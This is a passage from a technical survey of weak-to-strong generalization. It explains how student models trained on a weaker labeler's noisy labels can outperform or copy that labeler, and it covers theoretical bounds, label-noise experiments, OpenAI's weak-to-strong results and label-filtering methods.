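This filtering can turn a labeler loss of 0.1 into a student loss of 0.01. If a labeler with loss L has the best available output weights, its output is (1 − L) times the target plus an unrelated part with a mean square of L(1 − L). The missing fraction of the target adds L² to the labeler's loss and the unrelated part adds L(1 − L), for a total of L. A student that removes the whole unrelated part is left with (1 − L) times the target, so its loss is L².

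Medvedev and colleagues prove that no student of this kind can do much better. For a labeler loss of L, the student's loss is at least

(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4,

which is never below ¾L².

| Labeler's loss L | Lower limit on student's loss | L² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The limit applies to any features, including pretrained ones, and to any learning rule whose learned function would not fit the training labels better if scaled down. A slightly weaker bound has a short proof. We measure the size of a function by the square root of its mean square, so the target t has size 1.

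1. Scaling down the labeler's function w would not reduce its loss, so ‖w‖² ≤ ⟨w, t⟩. Its loss is L = 1 − 2⟨w, t⟩ + ‖w‖², which is then at most 1 − ‖w‖². The labeler's size is therefore at most √(1 − L).
2. By the same reasoning, the student's function is no larger than the labeler's.
3. A function of size at most √(1 − L) is at least 1 − √(1 − L) away from a target of size 1, so the student's loss is at least (1 − √(1 − L))², which is at least L²/4.

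If a second student learns from the first, and a third from the second, each student's predictions are no larger in norm than those of the model before it, so the bound holds for the whole chain. If the first labeler has a loss of 0.99, no student in the chain can have a loss below 0.81.

In simulations with purely linear units, Medvedev and colleagues fitted the curve

student's loss = 1.12 × (labeler's loss)^2.03,

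which turns a labeler loss of 0.05 into a student loss of about 0.0026. With ReLU units, the standard kind that output zero for negative inputs, the fitted curve was 1.18 × (labeler's loss)^1.85, so 0.5 becomes about 0.33. Both fits use the best stopping time for each labeler, and finding that time requires knowing the student's true loss.

The original proof for ReLU units gave an exponent of 1.49. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) raised it to 2 for targets made of a single type of pattern. Both ReLU results assume that replacing the network's features with Gaussian variables would not change the losses.

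The quadratic limit need not hold for a student that starts from pretrained output weights instead of zero. Such a student may already be closer to the target than the labeler is, in which case the labeler's loss no longer limits the student's final loss. Large language models usually start this way, so the limit does not automatically apply to them.

### A student that learns from near-guesses

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove a result that looks incompatible with that limit. As the problem grows, their labeler's error rate approaches 50%, but the error rate of the student trained on its labels approaches zero.

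The inputs are Gaussian, and the correct label is the sign of one hidden coordinate. The labeler trains on n correct labels, and the student trains on many more inputs that the labeler marked positive or negative. Both have more features than training examples, and both use the smallest weights that fit their training labels exactly. With the right weights, the student could reproduce the labeler perfectly.

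Their theorem makes an assumption about features rather than noise. The hidden coordinate must vary more strongly, relative to the others, in the student's features than in the labeler's. The student can use a strongly varying feature with small weights, so it relies more on that coordinate. The labeler's errors come from many weaker coordinates, which have little effect on the student's predictions. If the two had the same features, a student trained on labels with near-chance accuracy would also have near-chance accuracy.

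A classifier's accuracy in this model depends only on the ratio r between the hidden coordinate's contribution to its score and the contribution of everything else:

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(r)/π.

A labeler with r = 0.1 is right 53% of the time, and a student with r = 10 is right 97% of the time. The theorem states when r grows and when it shrinks as the problem gets larger. With too few of the labeler's labels, the student's accuracy is also close to chance. Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating the labeler once the labels far outnumber the features.

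The difference between the two results comes mainly from how they measure error. A labeler with a squared loss of 0.99 in Medvedev and colleagues' sense outputs 0.01 times the target plus an unrelated part of size 0.0995. If both are Gaussian and the correct label is the sign of the target, r is about 0.1 and the labeler is wrong 47% of the time. A student that removes all of the unrelated part predicts 0.01 times the target. Its squared loss is still 0.98 because its predictions are a hundred times too small, but their signs are always correct, so its error rate is zero.

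| | Medvedev and colleagues | Wu and Sahai |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Squared loss | Share of wrong labels |
| Labeler | Best possible output weights | Fits n correct labels exactly |
| Labels | Numerical outputs | Positive or negative |
| Student | Stops early | Fits every label exactly |
| Near-chance labeler | Student's loss stays near 1 | Student's error can approach zero |

The labelers also differ. With labels of +1 and −1, a labeler that is wrong nearly half the time has a squared loss of almost 2, and scaling its answers toward zero would reduce that loss. The quadratic limit excludes such labelers. Wu and Sahai note that training on the labeler's numerical scores would change only constants in their results, so this difference is smaller than it seems.

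The two-concept proof does not apply to Wu and Sahai's student because their theorem assumes that the target lies along a direction the student's features favor. A different target along an unfavored direction could produce the same labels, and the student would then learn the wrong target. Wu and Sahai acknowledge that real targets rarely align this well with the features, and they expect real students to reach an intermediate error rate. In their simulations with n = 50, the student's accuracy rose gradually with the number of labels.

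### When more training or more labels undo the gain

Filtering by a partly trained student also works when the student learns its own features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies artificial images that contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both. For example, a dog's face might be easy to recognize and its tail might be hard. The labeler is a linear network that cannot use the hard signal, so it guesses on images that contain only that signal. The student is a nonlinear network that can use both signals.

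Suppose that 40% of images show only the easy signal, 50% show both and 10% show only the hard one. The labeler is right whenever the easy signal is present and guesses otherwise, so its error is 5%. Of every 100 images, 60 show the hard signal, and 55 of those have correct labels because the easy signal is usually present too. The student can learn the hard signal from these images and use it where the labeler guesses.

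Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student reaches a true error near zero while it still disagrees with many of the labeler's wrong labels. In their experiments, when they kept training until the student fitted all the labels, its error rose back to about the labeler's. With scarcer data, a fully trained student memorizes the wrong labels through irrelevant details of individual images, but it can still reach a low true error if the data set is not too small.

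Limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as stopping training early. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the labeler and the student the same features and the same training rule, and train both to convergence. When the number of labels m is smaller than the number of features p, the student cannot recover all the labeler's weights and learns only the part that its m inputs determine.

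If all features vary equally, this does not help. On average, the student keeps a share m/p of the target and the same share of the labeler's error, so

student's error = (1 − m/p) × target's mean square + (m/p) × labeler's error.

This is below the labeler's error only if the labeler is worse than always predicting zero. But if some features vary much more than others, the m inputs carry more information about those features, so the student can keep most of the target while losing much of the labeler's error. For features whose variances fall off as a power law, Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate the values of m at which the student has lower error than the labeler. Depending on the noise and the rate of decay, these values form a single interval, two separate intervals or the whole range below p.

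They also study a student with more random features than its labeler. When labels are scarcer than the student's features, the student outperforms the labeler only within a bounded range of m, and further labels eventually eliminate the gain. When the student's features are scarcer, it outperforms the labeler only above a certain number of features, and more labels then help by reducing estimation error.

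## Experiments with artificial errors and with weak models as labelers

Experimenters have studied wrong labels in two ways. Some corrupt some of the correct labels by a rule they choose, so they know exactly how the labels go wrong, but the resulting errors may not resemble those of any real labeler. Others train the student on labels from a weaker model. These errors are realistic, but the experimenters don't control their pattern, and the student may already be able to do the task before it is trained on any labels.

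### Networks trained on random labels

Neural networks tolerate very high rates of random label error. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Once, before training, they changed each label with a fixed probability to one of the nine wrong digits. The network therefore could not average the errors away by seeing the same image with different labels.

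| Labels wrong | Student's true error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

In the last row the student's error is about a tenth of its labeler's. With two possible labels, an error rate of 80% would teach the student the opposite of the target concept. With ten labels and evenly spread errors, the correct digit gets 20% of the labels and each wrong digit about 9%, so the correct digit is still the most common label. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) puts the threshold for evenly spread errors at a rate of (c − 1)/c for c classes, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand.

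The labels still lose most of their value long before that point. Guan and colleagues suggest comparing noisy and correct labels by how much information they carry about the true digit. By that measure, a correct label carries 3.32 bits, a label that is wrong half the time carries 0.74 bits, and one that is wrong 80% of the time carries 0.064 bits. The 50,000 labels in the last row therefore carry about as much information as 960 correct ones.

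In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added random labels to a fixed number of correct ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, only 11 in 101 MNIST labels were right, yet a network reached 91% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85% with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a network's top five guesses included the correct class 70% of the time with five random labels per correct one.

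Their data also allow a rough check of the theory. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. Including the random labels, the totals are 22,000 and 510,000 examples, a 23-fold increase. The correct digit's lead over each wrong digit shrinks from 1/11 to 1/51 of the labels. If the data needed grows with the inverse square of that lead, as it does for random flips between two labels, the increase should be about 21-fold.

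Rolnick and colleagues then made one wrong digit more common than the others, with 20 noisy labels per correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread errors until that digit was almost as common as the correct one. This noise is class-dependent, and the result fits the theory for it.

Rolnick and colleagues also added images that did not belong in the data. Photographs of other kinds of objects, with random CIFAR-10 labels, did about half as much harm as mislabeled CIFAR-10 photographs, and images of pure static did none. These experiments are weak evidence about malicious noise, because an adversary would choose far more harmful inputs and labels. Rolnick and colleagues say that they treat unreliable labels as the output of a random process, not of an adversary, and in their experiments a wrong label never depends on what the image looks like.

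### Human errors at the same rate

People's errors depend on the image, and they are partly random and partly fixed for each person. Guan and colleagues report that eye specialists grading photographs of the retina on a five-point scale agreed with each other 55.4% of the time. When a specialist saw the same photograph again later, they gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time.

To compare human labeling errors with random ones, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image. They then made artificial labels with the same rates of confusion between classes. For example, if the workers labeled a quarter of the trucks as cars, a random quarter of the trucks were labeled as cars in the artificial set. They trained the same type of network on each set, then repeated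 the comparison on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, with one worker per image.

| Labels | Labels wrong | Student's error, human labels | Student's error, artificial labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9.0% | 12.2% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker per image | 17.2% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 22.3% | 13.3% |
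| CIFAR-100, one worker per image | 40.2% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

In the first row, the student is more accurate than its labeler if the label errors are random within each class and less accurate if they are human. This comparison assumes that the workers would make about as many mistakes on the test images as on the training images. The same network has an error rate of 7.1% when trained on correct labels, so random label errors add less than one percentage point to its error rate and human ones add five.

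Even the human label noise in the third row is partly artificial, because Wei and colleagues used the correct labels to select the workers' mistakes. This resembles label-only nasty noise with an adversary who can use only errors that workers actually made. The student still has a much lower error than its labels, so this adversary is far from the worst case.

On CIFAR-100 the difference between human and artificial errors nearly disappears, and both students are less accurate than the labels they were trained on. Some of the human "errors" are arguably correct. When a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, for example, the official label is "flatfish," but workers tended to answer "man."

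Human errors are not always hard to remove. DivideMix trains two networks, sets aside the labels that look wrong and learns from those images in other ways. Its error was 5.0% when trained on the majority labels and 7.4% when trained on the labels that were wrong 40% of the time. In both cases, it did about equally well when trained on the artificial labels. So the workers' mistakes on CIFAR-10 mislead ordinary training, but the images contain enough information to identify most of them.

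The opposite happened with text. In *AlleNoise*, Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) collected about 500,000 product titles from an online marketplace, sorted into 5,692 categories, with 15% of the products listed in the wrong category. They fine-tuned a language model on these labels and on several sets with artificial errors at the same rate.

| Errors in 15% of labels | Student's accuracy | Held-out errors that the student repeats |
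|---|---|---|
| None (correct labels) | 74.9% | – |
| Any wrong category, at random | 72.0% | almost none |
| A neighboring category, at random within each class | 71.8% | 2–8% |
| A category that a trained model tends to confuse with the right one | 70.8% | 2–8% |
| Real listing errors | 63.7% | up to 70% |

The last column concerns mislabeled products that the student never trained on. For up to 70% of them, it predicted the same wrong category the seller had chosen. It had not memorized those products, so it must have learned how sellers tend to mislabel. On these real errors, none of eight published methods for noisy labels did noticeably better than ordinary training.

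Rączkowska and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to specialized categories. Sellers often list safety shoes under derby shoes or ankle boots, and in many categories more than half of the products don't belong there. If sellers list some kind of product under one wrong category more often than under the right one, Massart's condition fails and the student will learn the wrong category.

The mislabeled products came from complaints and clean-ups, while the correctly labeled ones were popular items, so the two groups may differ in ways that sellers' mistakes don't explain. The experiment also cannot show when a student beats its labeler, because even when trained on correct labels, the student was wrong on 25% of products, while the sellers were wrong on 15%.

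Language models used as labelers also tend to repeat their errors. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) generated wrong labels ten times by uniform flips and ten times with a language model. The uniform flips fell on different inputs each time, while the language model's errors kept falling on the same ones. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) builds a test set in which experimenters can try to adjust how strongly the errors depend on the input. Each label comes from one voter chosen at random, which matches Massart noise as long as fewer than half of the voters are wrong on every input.

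### A weaker model as the labeler

The best-known experiments of the second kind are in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by researchers at OpenAI. They used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining computation varied by seven orders of magnitude. Each experiment had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label fresh inputs. This model is the labeler.
2. They fine-tuned a larger model on the labeler's labels. This is the student.
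3. They fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see what it could do at its best.

They report the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − labeler's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − labeler's accuracy).

If the labeler scores 60%, the student 70%, and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the share is one half. Any positive share means the student scored higher than its labeler.

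| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers | over 20% even with very weak labelers; often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest labelers; can exceed 40% when labeler and student are close in size |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students beat their labelers in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks and less of it on chess. Training in stages, with each model labeling data for a slightly larger one, helped on chess, but it helped little on language tasks and not at all on preferences.

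The chess labels were the labeler's single most probable moves, so any error it made on a position would be the same every time. In the other two settings the labels were probabilities, which, unlike a plain yes or no, can show where the labeler is unsure.

All the models had the same general design and pretraining data, so the experiments do not show how the result would change if the labeler and student came from different families and tended to make different mistakes.

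### Copying the labeler's errors

If a student agrees with its labeler more often than the labeler is right, it must be copying some of the labeler's errors. For example, if the labeler is right on 80% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 88%, the student copies errors on at least 8% of inputs, out of the 20% where the labeler is wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, agreement was often noticeably above the labeler's accuracy, on all three kinds of task and for models of all sizes, so the students learned some of their labelers' errors, though they corrected others.

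Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This is surprising, since a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. The OpenAI researchers suggest that one pretrained model may have trouble fitting another's errors, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

Students copied more of their labelers' errors the longer they trained. When the student was much larger than its labeler, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. The student was therefore learning the labeler's rule, including the parts that were wrong, and not memorizing individual labels, since it had not yet seen any of them twice. Theorems on partly trained students predict this pattern.

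On the language tasks, stopping at the step with the highest true accuracy raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points over training to the end. Stopping at the step that best fitted held-out weak labels gave only about a third of that gain. On the preference task, stopping at the best step raised the share by about 5 points. Finding the best step requires correct labels, so someone with only weak labels could not use this method, but the gain measures how much the student loses by copying the weak labels.

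The researchers also changed the training target so that the student could disagree with its labeler. The new target was a mixture:

(1 − α) × the labeler's probability + α × the student's own answer.

The student's own answer counted as a firm yes or no, and α rose to 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest labeler and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its training labels.

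The method rewards a student for agreeing with its own answers, so it helps only if the student's initial answers are good. It slightly hurt smaller students. It also relies on about half of the correct answers being "yes," which the labels alone do not guarantee. In each batch, the method took the student's own answer to be "yes" for the half of the examples that the student rated most likely to be "yes."

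Several remedies designed for random errors did not help these students. A loss function built to resist noisy labels was no better than the standard one. Adding random flips to the weak labels made the labeler harder to imitate early in training but did not improve the final result. Extra flips help in Blum and Mitchell's co-training because the errors there are already random within each class and the flips even out their rates, but a weak model's errors have more structure.

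### Changing the errors but not the error rate

The weak labelers in these experiments differed in both their error rates and their patterns of errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Appendix E) held the error rate fixed and changed only the pattern.

In the cleanest version, they took the internal activations of a GPT-4-family model on science questions, as a long list of numbers for each question. The student was a linear classifier that used the whole list. They compared three labelers:

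- *Errors that the student can reproduce exactly.* The labeler was a linear classifier that used only the first part of the list. The student hardly improved on it and agreed with its labels far more often than they were right.
- *Errors that the student cannot reproduce.* The researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the first labeler's. The student was then substantially more accurate than its labels.
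- *Both.* They took a labeler that used the first 300 numbers and flipped some of its labels at random. The student recovered roughly the accuracy of that labeler before the flips.

In the third case, which had both kinds of error, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as ERM does for the labeler that misplaces part of its cutoff and scatters the rest of its errors.

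The first student's class contained many classifiers that used the whole list, but, as in the two-concept proof, the labels did not favor any of them over the labeler's own classifier.

The researchers then made artificial labels for their ordinary language tasks, all with the same error rate as a real weak model. They flipped the labels of random examples, the longest or shortest examples, the ones a strong model was least sure about, or the ones it was most confidently right about. The results varied widely even though the labels were equally accurate. The student learned errors on the longest texts much faster than it learned a weak model's errors. Its accuracy on the true labels often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

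The most extreme test put the labeler's answer in the question. Each prompt ended by stating "I think this is" correct or incorrect, according to the weak label, and asking for the student's view, so the student only had to repeat what it had just read. The average share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the mixed target.

These tests support the theory more directly than the main experiments, because only the pattern of errors changes. They also point to a risk with human labelers. Today's students were pretrained on enormous amounts of human writing, but not to predict what a smaller model would say. The OpenAI researchers warn that a very capable model may therefore imitate human errors much more easily than the errors of a small model. If so, their main results overstate how well students would learn from human labels.

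### What the student already knew

A student may also beat its labeler because it could already do the task. The largest models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* often did about as well with five correctly labeled examples in the prompt as after full fine-tuning on correct labels. The models' pretraining data very likely included questions much like those in the science test. If a student can already do the task, the weak labels only have to indicate which of its existing abilities to use.

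Pretraining gives the student information besides the labels, so it can beat a fixed labeler despite the limit for fixed errors. The share recovered therefore depends on both what the student knows and how the labels are wrong, and these two effects are hard to separate.

On chess puzzles, training on weak labels could make the student worse. The models' pretraining data included many chess games, and some of the large models solved more puzzles without fine-tuning than after training on a much weaker model's moves. Even after that training, they still solved more puzzles than the weaker model.

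Another test suggests that students learn more from weak labels than their answers show. The researchers used correct labels to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, the probe averaged 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% on models first fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore made the right answers easier to read from the student's activations, although training the probe still required correct labels.

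The researchers used images to reduce the role of prior knowledge. The labeler was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet. The students used image features from DINO, a method that learns from pictures without class labels.

| Student's features | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
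| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

These students had never seen the class names, so they could not recall the answers. But their features already grouped similar pictures together, and a linear classifier on such features cannot easily copy an error that affects one picture and not others like it. This is close to the neighbor assumption in Lang and colleagues' theorem. The experiment is better evidence that weak labels can be enough, although it covers only one labeler and one data set.

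### Filtering the weak labels

Removing wrong labels before training can keep a student from learning many of its labeler's errors. The simplest filter keeps only the labels the labeler is most confident in. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, this filter helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, and stopped helping when accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a separate network to filter the labels. It uses the labeler's internal activations at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They train this network on questions with known answers, apply it to different questions of the same type, and train the student only on the highest-scoring labels. The table shows accuracy for the largest student in most settings. "Unfiltered" means the same number of weak labels, chosen without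 the filter.

| Task and student | Labeler | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
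| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 45.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |

Filtered labels were about as good as correct ones in most of these rows. The clear exception was OLMo2 on chess, where the student trained on filtered labels scored 13 points lower than with correct labels. Across all eight multiple-choice students, filtered labels were statistically indistinguishable from correct ones in five cases, better in one and worse in two.

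The filter needs many correct labels. For the multiple-choice tasks, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 questions with known answers from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. For chess, they used one set of solved puzzles to train the filter and another 10,000 to teach the labelers to write moves properly. In the multiple-choice tasks, they also used the correct answers to the target questions to decide how many labels to keep, but not which ones.

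Fewer correct labels may be enough. In a test on chess, a filter scored a correct label above a wrong one 76% of the time when trained on 100 puzzles, 84% with 1,000 and 96% with 50,000. But the filter must suit the type of task. One trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions scored the correct label higher only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

After filtering, the student no longer learns from typical weak labels. About 97.5% of the labels Qwen3-14B learned from were correct in the multiple-choice tasks and about 95% in chess, though only 69% of Qwen3-8B's were correct in mathematics. The method works mainly by finding a nearly clean subset, so we can learn little from it about how wrong labels affect a student. Filtering also changes which inputs the student sees, since it tends to keep easier chess puzzles, and the label-only noise models don't account for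 that.

This selection explains why Qwen3-14B learned more chess from filtered weak labels than from correct labels on randomly chosen puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the labeler's moves with the official solutions, accuracy changed only from 44.1% to 43.6%. Easier puzzles alone do not explain the advantage, because a random selection of equally easy puzzles with ordinary weak labels gave only 35.9%.

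Other filters that need no correct labels did less well. For OLMo2-13B on multiple choice, keeping the labeler's most confident answers gave 75.1%, barely above the unfiltered 74.7%, and keeping the answers on which two weak labelers agreed gave 76.7%. For Qwen3-14B, the agreement filter gave 85.1%, slightly worse than no filter. Two models can agree because both are right or because they share a mistake, and an agreement filter keeps the answers in both cases.

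A small set of correct labels from the target task can also show how far to trust the filter. For any cutoff score fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error rate among the labels that pass by

observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of passing labels that someone has checked. If 3% of the checked labels are wrong, about 306 checks are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%. In one test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used this bound to choose a cutoff that kept 16% of the labels, and the error rate among those stayed below their target of 10%. Because they chose among many cutoffs using the same data, the formula as it stands does not fully cover that use.

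### Gains that do not come from the labels

Qwen3-14B reached 38.1% on chess after training on unfiltered labels from a model that solves only 6.9% of puzzles. Correct labels gave it only 1.8 points more. The students scored zero before training in part because they often failed to write a valid move. Any labels in the right format could fix that, even if the moves were bad, so part of the gain from training probably has little to do with label accuracy. Accuracy clearly mattered for OLMo2-13B, which scored 16 points higher with correct labels than with unfiltered ones.

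The measured benefit of weak labels also depends on the baseline. Before training, Qwen3-14B answered 79.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while its labeler answered 52.6% correctly. By the OpenAI researchers' formula, the student had recovered 78% of the gap before it saw any labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the untrained student, which better tests what the labels add. By their measure, OLMo2-13B improved only 12% as much with unfiltered labels as with correct ones, and 96% as much with filtered labels.

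In mathematics, the student wrote out solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded those whose answers matched the labeler's. Qwen3-8B improved from 18.9% to 26.0% with unfiltered rewards, almost as much as with correct ones. This result could be misleading, because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve even when rewards have little to do with correctness.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B as the student, from a family in which that effect is much weaker, and Gemma3-1B as the labeler. Unfiltered rewards now lowered the student's accuracy from 45.8% to 43.0%, slightly below the labeler's 43.5%. Selecting the labeler's most confident answers lowered it further, to 41.3%. With the filter, which they had trained on simpler mathematics problems with known answers, accuracy rose to 51.1%.
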